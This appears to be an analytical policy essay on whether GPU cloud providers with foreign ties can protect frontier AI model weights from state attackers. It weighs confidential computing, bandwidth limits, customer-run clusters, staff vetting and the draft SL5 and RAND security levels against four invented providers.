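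Researchers showed in 2025 that such attacks are cheap. A team at KU Leuven, working with the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a homemade module that cost less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. The researchers obtained signing keys from a fully up-to-date Intel machine. With those keys, they could pass Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection.

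The second result is worse for a developer than the theft of one server's data. An operator could attack one of its own machines in advance, without touching the customer's, and then use the stolen signing key to make an unprotected machine look genuine. The developer's key server would receive a valid report and send the model's key to the unprotected machine.

Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors, so customers would have to wait for new hardware.

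This position is reasonable for many customers, because a burglar has to get past guards and cameras, and most of the provider's engineers work far from the machines. But the guards work for the provider or its landlord. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that an attacker using TEE.fail must also compromise the core of the operating system. That is a real obstacle for an intruder, but a provider already controls both the building and the host's operating system.

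Because physical access defeats the encryption, a state's power to order an operator to open the building matters more. Police could leave the servers running and bring in a specialist to extract readable data, which they couldn't get if the encryption held. Whether this would be legal depends on the country's powers to compel operators and to hack. It would be easy to disguise, since technicians open servers in large clusters every day to replace failed parts.

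#### Can someone vouch for the building?

A developer can make forged reports less useful by accepting reports only from specific processors that it knows are in a safe place. Chuang and colleagues suggest this, and some services have begun to do it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related system in which an organization endorses its own machines, on the grounds that guarded data centers resist physical attack better.

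The provider's endorsement of a machine helps against an attacker who sets up a fake one somewhere else. It is circular when the provider is the suspect, because the company vouching for the machine would be the same one a state has ordered to cooperate. An inspector who works for the developer would be better, especially if the inspector seals the servers and comes back to check the seals.

#### Attacks that need only software

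Some recent attacks use only software and need no physical tampering. *TDXRay* (2026) describes one that a malicious or compromised cloud operator could carry out on Intel's protected machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another, which extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. A developer can avoid that generation but can't know which one researchers or intelligence agencies will break next.

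*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's part of the system, concludes that this part secures bulk data but not always the information around that data, and that its proprietary components still hinder outside analysis. Customers therefore have to take more on trust than the word "proof" suggests, although these findings aren't evidence that anyone can copy weights that way.

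Customers who use confidential computing have to trust the chipmakers in particular. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and they hold the secrets that attestation depends on. A French developer that uses confidential computing on a Dutch-owned cloud would reduce its exposure to the Netherlands but would still depend on companies that the US government can give orders to. There is no public evidence that the US government has ordered a chipmaker to certify a fake machine as genuine.

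Hardware could eventually remove some of this dependence. Thiergart and colleagues want GPUs that block the host without help from the main processor, detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, already leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. But chipmakers need years to design such features, and buyers have to ask for them before the design is final. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth, which suggests that experts consider the work valuable and unfinished.

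### Limiting how fast data can leave

A bandwidth limit works on a different principle. It allows for the possibility that a thief can read the weights, and makes them too large to send out in a useful time. Over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, the 2-terabyte model would take

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds ≈ 185 days.

Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft doesn't set a number, since the right limit depends on the model's size and the attacker.

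The figure of 185 days depends on several assumptions:

- The limited connection is the only way out. A separate management network, a backup line or a technician with a bag of disks would defeat it.
- The thief sends the weights at full size. Compressing them to a quarter would cut the time to about 46 days.
- Nobody notices for the whole period, or somebody notices and can't stop it. An alarm after a week would limit the loss to about 4% of the file.
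- The model is still worth stealing six months later.
- Nobody who wants the weights can raise the limit.

The last assumption is the weakest on a rented cluster. If the limit is set on the provider's own network switch, a manager who is ordered to lift it can do so. The developer could instead enforce the limit with its own device, in a locked cage that only the developer's staff can open. To get around the device, the provider would have to run another cable or remove the disks, which is harder to do from another country than changing a switch setting and easier to see on camera.

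Useful traffic also has to fit through the connection. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, an eight-GPU server running a much smaller model produced about 6,000 tokens per second under heavy load. At roughly four characters, or 32 bits, per token, that comes to

6,000 × 32 = 192,000 bits per second.

One megabit per second could therefore carry the text from about five such servers. A service with 1,000 of them would need around 192 megabits per second, and a thief who took over the whole connection could send out 2 terabytes in less than a day. A strict bandwidth limit suits a training cluster or a small internal deployment, where little data has to leave. For a popular chatbot, it gives the defenders only hours to stop a theft, so they also need someone to watch the traffic. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

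### Separating the people who run the machines

Developers can also change who operates the hardware. This doesn't depend on the strength of any chip, but it costs much more in staff.

In a **customer-run cluster**, the developer leases space in a building, installs and runs its own servers, writes or inspects its own control plane, and employs the people who repair the equipment. The landlord supplies power, cooling and security at the building's entrance. The draft SL5 Standard is the closest published design for such a site. It allows only people with the highest level of vetting to enter the protected area unescorted, requires two of them to be present at all times, and requires a continuous escort for vendors. The escorts would also have to understand the vendors' work, unlike most of Microsoft's digital escorts.

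The developer is then no longer a GPU cloud customer in the usual sense. It can't rent an extra thousand GPUs for a month, and it needs its own engineers on call overnight. It also takes on the provider's personnel risk, because its own engineers may also be open to pressure through their families, debts or foreign citizenship. A large laboratory can afford this, but most startups can't. In a cheaper version, the provider still owns the servers, but the customer has sole control of the logins and locks.

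**A local subsidiary with only local staff** lets customers keep the convenience of a cloud. A Dutch-owned provider could put its Missouri site under an American company and give privileged access only to people who live in the United States. An engineer in Amsterdam or Tel Aviv would then have no login to hand over, so the Dutch or Israeli government would gain much less by threatening that engineer.

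The parent would still choose the subsidiary's managers and could replace any who refused a request, unless it had given up most of its votes under a proxy agreement. Engineers abroad could still reach the machines through control-plane updates, so the subsidiary would need its own qualified reviewers and the power to refuse an update.

Local staff also give the local government more power, since everyone with access lives under its jurisdiction. An American developer may welcome that at a site in Missouri, but a French developer worried about the US government would not.

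The table shows how far each measure closes the three routes to a provider's copy of the weights.

| Measure | Lawful order to the provider | Pressure from an owner or director | Compromised employee of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Closed for stored files; open while the model runs | The same | The same |
| Confidential computing, with software the developer has checked | Mostly closed for remote copying; open if the order includes physical access | The same, since managers control the technicians | Mostly closed for remote engineers; open for a technician with the right equipment |
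| Bandwidth limit that the developer controls | Slows copying over the network; doesn't stop removal of disks | The same | Slows remote engineers, by months if the limit is strict |
| Customer-run cluster in a leased building | Mostly closed, but police can enter and the state can order the developer or landlord to help | Mostly closed; a landlord's owner can influence only the building | Closed for the provider's staff; the developer's own staff become the risk |
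| Local subsidiary with local staff | Harder for the parent's government, easier for the local one | Open unless the parent gives up control | Mostly closed for repair staff abroad; open for developers who write its code |

The measures work better together because each has different weaknesses. Customer-held keys make stolen disks unreadable, so a thief has to target a running machine. Confidential computing keeps remote administrators out of that machine, and if they get in anyway, the bandwidth limit slows the removal of data, which leaves more time to stop it. If the developer also controls the cage around the servers, the provider's owners and engineers can do little to help a foreign state get the data.

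The government of the country where the building stands can still send people inside. If an American developer did all of this in Finland, it would matter much less whether its provider was Dutch, but the machines' location in Finland would matter just as much. Encryption also can't keep a service running. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's design doesn't cover attacks that cut off a customer's machine, so a government could still order the provider to switch off a model that neither of them can read.

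## Do foreign ties rule a provider out against state attackers?

A foreign tie rules a provider out if it lets the attacking state get a readable copy of the weights and nobody beyond that state's reach can prevent this. On an ordinary rented cluster, a tie meets both conditions if it gives the state control of the building where the model runs or the company that operates the machines. Customers and providers can remove or contain most other ties, such as employing engineers with relatives in Russia. But a state can also steal a model from a provider with no foreign ties, and no provider today can credibly promise to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

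### Exclude, contain or trust nobody

Supporters of exclusion think no safeguard makes foreign control or foreign-based staff acceptable. The US Commerce Department rejected the safeguards Kaspersky offered partly for this reason, since people under Russian jurisdiction would still have written the software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefly took a similar position in 2025 on foreign engineers working on Pentagon systems. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that Trump administration officials also considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026.

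The case for excluding providers with foreign ties is that a customer can check which countries a provider's staff work in far more easily than whether those staff would resist their own police. A secret order to a company, or a threat to an engineer's parents, may leave no sign until the model weights have been stolen, and nobody can take them back. Safeguards also tend to become formalities when they cost money, as happened with Microsoft's digital escorts.

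If a government extended exclusion to foreign nationals, it would lose many AI researchers whom foreign competitors want to hire. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. A ban on foreign nationals would remove fewer than 70%, because some of these researchers are US citizens or permanent residents.

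Just Security argues for mitigation instead. AI companies would adopt technology control plans, which are written rules for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defense contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades to employ foreigners lawfully. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government blacklists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would answer questions about their travel, finances and contacts abroad. The few who could move raw model weights would go through vetting close to that for a government clearance.

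Mitigation becomes more practical as fewer people have access, because a company can seriously examine the relatives, debts and travel of 30 people every year, but not of 3,000. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

An AI company that rents a cluster can screen its own staff, but it has to trust the provider to screen the provider's staff. Screening employees also doesn't protect against an owner who can replace the managers.

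In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing facility can make full use of frontier models and also defend them against high-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo proposes that the government own a set of data centers and run them with private companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. Smaller pilot sites, which would run models but not pretrain them, would come first.

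There is good reason to consider a provider's nationality even if every commercial cloud would fail against a state attacker. Nevo still wants the government to trace components that come from hostile countries. Nationality also affects which models a state might target. Even a top cyber power can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so it has to choose its targets. If it can simply order the provider to cooperate, it may do so even for a model that wouldn't justify a billion-dollar operation.

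### The SL5 draft and foreign ties

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 Standard to defend against the strongest attacker RAND describes, a state operation with about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. If foreign ownership alone disqualified a provider, this standard would be the natural place for that rule.

The draft mentions foreign ties mostly in passages it quotes from NIST, whose catalog of security controls it builds on. NIST's explanation of supplier reviews includes foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) among the factors to assess. Its explanation of how to screen outside developers mentions citizenship and nationality, and says a review may also cover who owns the company. These passages list factors to examine but don't specify which findings would disqualify a supplier.

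Thiergart and colleagues add no ban on foreign owners or foreign citizens. In their own guidance, they ask organizations to assess all suppliers continuously against the same criteria, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and assign outside developers a sensitivity level, as they would for staff. In an appendix, they list an open question about equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens and for offices in other countries. That question would make little sense if such people could never qualify.

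Documents outside the draft could still impose a nationality rule. A separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, sets the criteria for passing vetting, so a provider has to check it before assuming a foreign engineer is eligible. The complete standard will also build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for clouds that hold secret information. A company needs a US clearance for that work, and the clearance is subject to the government's rules on foreign ownership.

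#### Five tiers of staff

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below it.

| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form modeled on the one for US clearances; confidentiality agreement; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kind of agreement, with periodic checks of criminal records and accounts |
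| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the job; new screening every 13 months |

An engineer at SenL-3 or above with a brother in St. Petersburg would presumably have to tell the company about him. The company could then move the engineer to other work, or help if someone threatens the brother. This works only if the engineer reports honestly, so the rule probably wouldn't expose an engineer whom a state has already recruited.

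Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. They call the five tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Private investigators can't search intelligence files. California law is another obstacle, because job applicants there can ask for a copy of an outside investigator's report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show the candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

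The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* later rewords the screening rule to offer a choice between these private tiers and a formal partnership with government, which it calls the stronger option. The US government took a first step in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting. A Dutch-owned cloud with engineers in Tel Aviv would probably find that help harder to get than an American one. Foreign ties could therefore make SL5 harder for a provider to reach, even if no rule forbids them.

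Vetting also creates records worth stealing. RAND notes that hackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to access tens of millions of US clearance forms at the government's personnel office. Those forms list relatives abroad, debts and past trouble. If a provider collects similar forms from its engineers, attackers could use them to coerce those engineers, so the provider should protect the forms almost as carefully as the model weights.

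#### A network nobody can log in to from abroad

The draft's network rules restrict foreign staff more than its personnel rules do. The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Within it, the weights stay in "enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively. A support engineer in Shanghai or Amsterdam therefore could not log in, regardless of nationality.

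Offices elsewhere can join the wider SL5 network over encrypted links, but they can't join an enclave. Each office has to meet the same physical standard as the data center, and each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers. A foreign office could qualify in principle, but few providers would build a shielded, windowless facility for a small night shift.

Isolation does not remove the risk from people inside the building or people who approve the code. It also does not resolve who should certify the site. Under the draft, the organization's own chief security officer or site manager does this, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance. The problem is worse for a foreign-controlled provider, whose owner could appoint the person who signs the certificate.

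No GPU cloud can sell SL5 security today. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 task force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and MATS, a research training program, describes it as still building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers. The design wouldn't suit a public chatbot because outside users couldn't connect to it. It is intended mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research.

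### What RAND asks of staff and suppliers

RAND's lists start lower and show where ownership begins to matter. Each level includes the measures below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Insider-threat program; several people approve sensitive access | Advanced insider-threat program; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Supervision of everyone who physically reaches the weights; personal protection for key people |
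| Suppliers | As secure as the developer | No third-party access to the weights; code audits for all hardware | Software and hardware only from in-house teams or extremely reliable makers |
| Owners | No separate measure | Vetting of investors and others with influence | No further measure |
| Network | Dedicated devices for the weights | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing | Complete isolation, except for production use |
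| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

An ordinary cloud can fit the SL3 column, which includes securing the cloud network if a developer uses one. Renting becomes difficult at SL4, where RAND's rule against third-party access excludes a normal managed cluster because the provider's administrators are third parties, wherever they live.

SL5 might indirectly impose a citizenship requirement. RAND wants protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, which is generally reserved for US citizens. But RAND's list covers how to protect the weights and does not specify who would be eligible.

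RAND's experts rated extortion as one of a state's more promising methods, yet personal protection for the people who handle sensitive material appears only at SL5, which seems too late. Well before that level, a provider whose engineers have families in the attacking state should want at least a way for them to report threats and support for those who do.

RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. A provider with excellent encryption therefore still needs to address the risks from its staff, and one with an all-American workforce still needs to patch its software.

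### What developers promise about cloud partners

A developer's published security policy might determine which clouds it is allowed to use. These policies are now common. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, though most such commitments remain voluntary.

Few of the commitments are specific enough to guide the choice of a provider. Nevo criticized Google DeepMind's 2025 policy for including only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI's 2025 policy for including no commitment to concrete security measures in a similar case. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, still finds a general lack of detail about how companies would secure their riskier models, and puts frontier developers at roughly SL3.

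The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how a model would meet its security standard in a cloud partner's environment. But the standard did not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, so a cloud could meet it without being safe against the attackers discussed here. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic has since described some measures that resemble SL4, including limits on outgoing data. It enforces those limits in the network, while RAND wants them in hardware.

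A more useful policy would list the people at a cloud partner who can access the weights in readable form, the countries they work in, and the attackers the developer expects the partner to stop. Developers may have such terms in private contracts, but outsiders can't tell.

Anthropic's own experience shows that a weak supplier can let intruders in. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorized group reportedly reached the model through access that the company had given to a contractor. Using a model isn't the same as copying its weights, and the commentary doesn't connect the group with any state.

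### Four invented providers

The test used here assumes that everyone the attacking state can command or coerce will do what it asks. The provider fails if those people can get a readable copy of the weights out before someone beyond that state's reach can stop them. It also fails if it lacks the ordinary defenses for the level, because the state could then hack it without those people's help.

The customer is an American developer with an unreleased model. It is considering four providers:

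- **Prairie** has American owners, staff and sites. It checks new employees' criminal records and past jobs, and sells managed clusters.
- **Polder** is Dutch-owned and has machines in Missouri. Engineers in Amsterdam and Tel Aviv maintain its control plane. Many came from Yandex and some have parents in Russia, but the company has no Russian owner, office or supplier.
- **Nightshift** is American-owned, also with machines in Missouri. A team in Shanghai answers tickets overnight and can log in to customers' servers.
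- **Dune** belongs to a Gulf state. The developer leases a hall in that country, installs its own servers and runs them with its own staff.

| Provider | SL3 | SL4 against Russia | SL4 against China | SL4 against the owner's government | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie | Yes, with an insider-threat program | Not as sold | Not as sold | Doesn't arise for an American developer | No |
| Polder | Yes, on the same condition | Not as sold, and harder to fix | Not as sold | Not as sold, though an attack is unlikely | No |
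| Nightshift | Yes, with tight limits on the Shanghai team | Not as sold | No, while the team has access or writes code | Doesn't arise for an American developer | No |
| Dune | Yes, if the developer's own security is good | Possible | Possible | No | No |

"Not as sold" means the standard service fails but a specially isolated version might pass. The verdicts are judgments about each design, not official ratings.

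#### At SL3

SL3 covers attacks by criminals and lone insiders, so a provider's foreign ties make little difference. Prairie's background checks aren't enough by themselves, because a disgruntled engineer may have a clean record. Both Prairie and Polder need an insider-threat program and software that makes the weights hard to copy.

Nightshift also has the problem that session recordings are less likely to deter a thief in Shanghai. It could reach SL3 by requiring the team to request temporary access and preventing it from accessing the weights. Dune does surprisingly well because none of its own employees has a login.

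An SL3 verdict shouldn't reassure a developer if a state wants its model. RAND classifies attackers by how much they can spend, and a government that owns the provider may need to spend very little to get the model.

#### At SL4

Prairie has no foreign ties but still fails at SL4. Russia or China could bribe one of its administrators, and criminal record checks wouldn't reveal the bribe. To pass, Prairie would have to isolate the developer's machines, keep its own staff away from readable weights and limit how fast data can leave, all of which help against both states.

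Polder is no weaker than Prairie against China, since its Yandex past gives Beijing no advantage. It starts from a weaker position against Russia, because Moscow can threaten some of its engineers' parents and can find their former colleagues. An isolated cluster with its own American team would address the risk from engineers' logins, but not the risk from control-plane updates. For those, Polder would need independent reviewers who have no exposure to Russia and can refuse any update, and the developer would need the right to delay or inspect updates.

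With those changes, Polder could be nearly as secure as an equally isolated Prairie. It would probably still be slightly riskier against Russia, because independent reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw and Polder's early engineers know the system best. A developer that considers Russia its main threat could reasonably pay more for Prairie, but this reason doesn't apply to one that fears China instead.

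The Dutch government could order Polder's parent to help, and the standard service couldn't prevent it. Dutch law requires such an order to have a purpose and independent approval, so one is unlikely to affect an American developer.

Nightshift fails against China because Chinese police can visit its team in Shanghai, and nobody there can safely refuse them. It would return to Prairie's position if it closed the team's accounts, took the team off any code that reaches American machines, and had someone independent examine the code the team had already written. Polder has no comparable way to remove its engineers' family ties to Russia, but it is much safer than Nightshift against China today.

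Dune's security against state attackers depends mostly on the developer. If the developer vets its own staff and controls its own network, Russian and Chinese agents would gain little by recruiting Dune's employees, who only supply power, cooling and guards. But the Gulf state could send specialists into the hall while the servers are running. Current hardware can't be relied on to resist someone who can open it, and an American developer would have no authority above the government to appeal to in that country.

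If the same hall stood in Texas, the Gulf state would still own Dune but could no longer send police. It could still ask Dune's guards to let someone in, so the developer should employ its own guards for the inner doors and watch the cameras itself. Dune might then pass at SL4 even against its owner.

#### At SL5

All four providers fail at SL5 against any top state attacker. Prairie's nationality doesn't protect it, because over several years an attacker can combine recruited insiders, unknown software flaws, tampered hardware and a physical break-in. Dune's customer-run cluster is closest to the SL5 design, but it is in the wrong country if its owner is the attacker. It would also need years of work on isolation, vetting and hardware that nobody can yet buy.

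### Ties that no measure contains

Prairie shows that a provider can fail without foreign ties, as do real cases. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, had no Russian parent, but hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence used its updates to reach other organizations. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon among those affected.

State ownership, a domestic location and isolation from the internet aren't sufficient protection either. The uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz was run by Iran's government, and its control systems were cut off from the internet. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, still damaged the plant's centrifuges. RAND cites reporting that the attackers set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and that they attacked five vendors first.

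A foreign tie should rule a provider out only if it gives someone a way to read the weights. A foreign fund with 5% of the shares and no board seat has no such access, and neither does an engineer with relatives in Russia who works only on billing. Both may be worth asking about, but rejecting the provider over them would give up good capacity for almost no added security.

Two ties are different because no known measure contains them:

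1. **The attacking state controls the place where the model runs.** Encryption can protect stored files there, but not reliably a running model. The developer can move the machines to another country or use the site only for encrypted storage.
2. **The attacking state controls the company that operates the machines.** Its managers can approve access, replace reluctant staff and release altered software. The developer has to take over operation itself, or the state has to give up control in a way that an outside government can enforce.

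Privileged staff who live in the attacking state also rule a provider out for as long as they have access. This tie differs from the other two because the provider can end it in an afternoon by closing the accounts, although it then has to review the code those staff have written. If a customer fears that state and the provider refuses to close the accounts, the customer should choose another provider.

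Exclusion is the right rule when the attacking state controls the provider, but a poor rule for other foreign ties. Moscow might be able to pressure a former Yandex engineer in Amsterdam, but separation of duties, independent review and support for the engineer can block much of that pressure. People at a company that the Russian state controls have no such protection, because the person who should enforce the safeguards takes instructions from the attacker.

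### A European developer worried about the United States

Suppose a French developer trusts its own government but fears the US government, perhaps because the developer's model has become strategically important. It applies the same test to the same four providers, and asks Prairie, Polder and Nightshift for machines in Finland.

| Provider | SL4 against the United States | Deciding tie |
|---|---|---|
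| Prairie | No | Washington can order the parent company to retrieve what it controls |
| Polder | Possible on an isolated European cluster | Its American subsidiary must have no way to reach the machines |
| Nightshift | No | The same as Prairie, and its Shanghai team is exposed to China as well |
| Dune | Uncertain | The Gulf state may cooperate with Washington |

Prairie was a reasonable starting point and is now unacceptable, although its security hasn't changed. Moving the machines to Finland doesn't solve this, because Prairie would still control them. Prairie could offer to hire only European administrators, but its American managers could still direct them and its American engineers would still write the updates. The Commerce Department used this argument against Kaspersky. A French official who accepts it about a Russian company has to explain why it wouldn't apply to an American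 cloud provider.

The French developer has already decided that it wants protection if American restraint fails, so only Prairie's ability to resist an attack counts here. The United States has independent courts and a record of restraint toward allies, which Russia doesn't. These are good reasons to think an American attack is less likely, but they don't help Prairie resist one.

Polder becomes the best of the four. The Yandex history that made it suspect in Missouri does not matter when the attacker is Washington. Its weak point is the American subsidiary, whose staff must have no logins, keys or role in releasing code for the Finnish site. Polder would also need protection against American hacking, which doesn't depend on a subsidiary. If Russia also wants the model, the developer would still have to consider that threat and might end up paying for both sets of changes.

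Dune is hard to judge. American police can't enter a data hall in the Gulf, and the provider's staff have no access to the servers. But a state that depends on the US government for its supply of AI chips has a strong reason to grant a quiet American request. A French developer should also ask whether anything like the monitoring system that G42 agreed to build for the US government would run on its cluster.

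All four providers also rent out or house American chips, so confidential computing would still leave the developer dependent on American chipmakers. The developer has no practical alternative at frontier scale, so a European cluster reduces American leverage but doesn't end it. The developer has more choice over other equipment. For example, the two encryption devices on each link in the SL5 draft could come from makers in different countries, so that a secret order from one government wouldn't compromise both.

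At SL5 the answer is again no, and it is further from changing. The draft relies heavily on American standards and treats partnership with government as the strongest form of vetting, which doesn't help if the US government is the expected thief. France would have to provide the investigators, the cleared staff and probably the building. Nevo's government-owned data centers would have the same flaw for a French customer, because the US government would own them.
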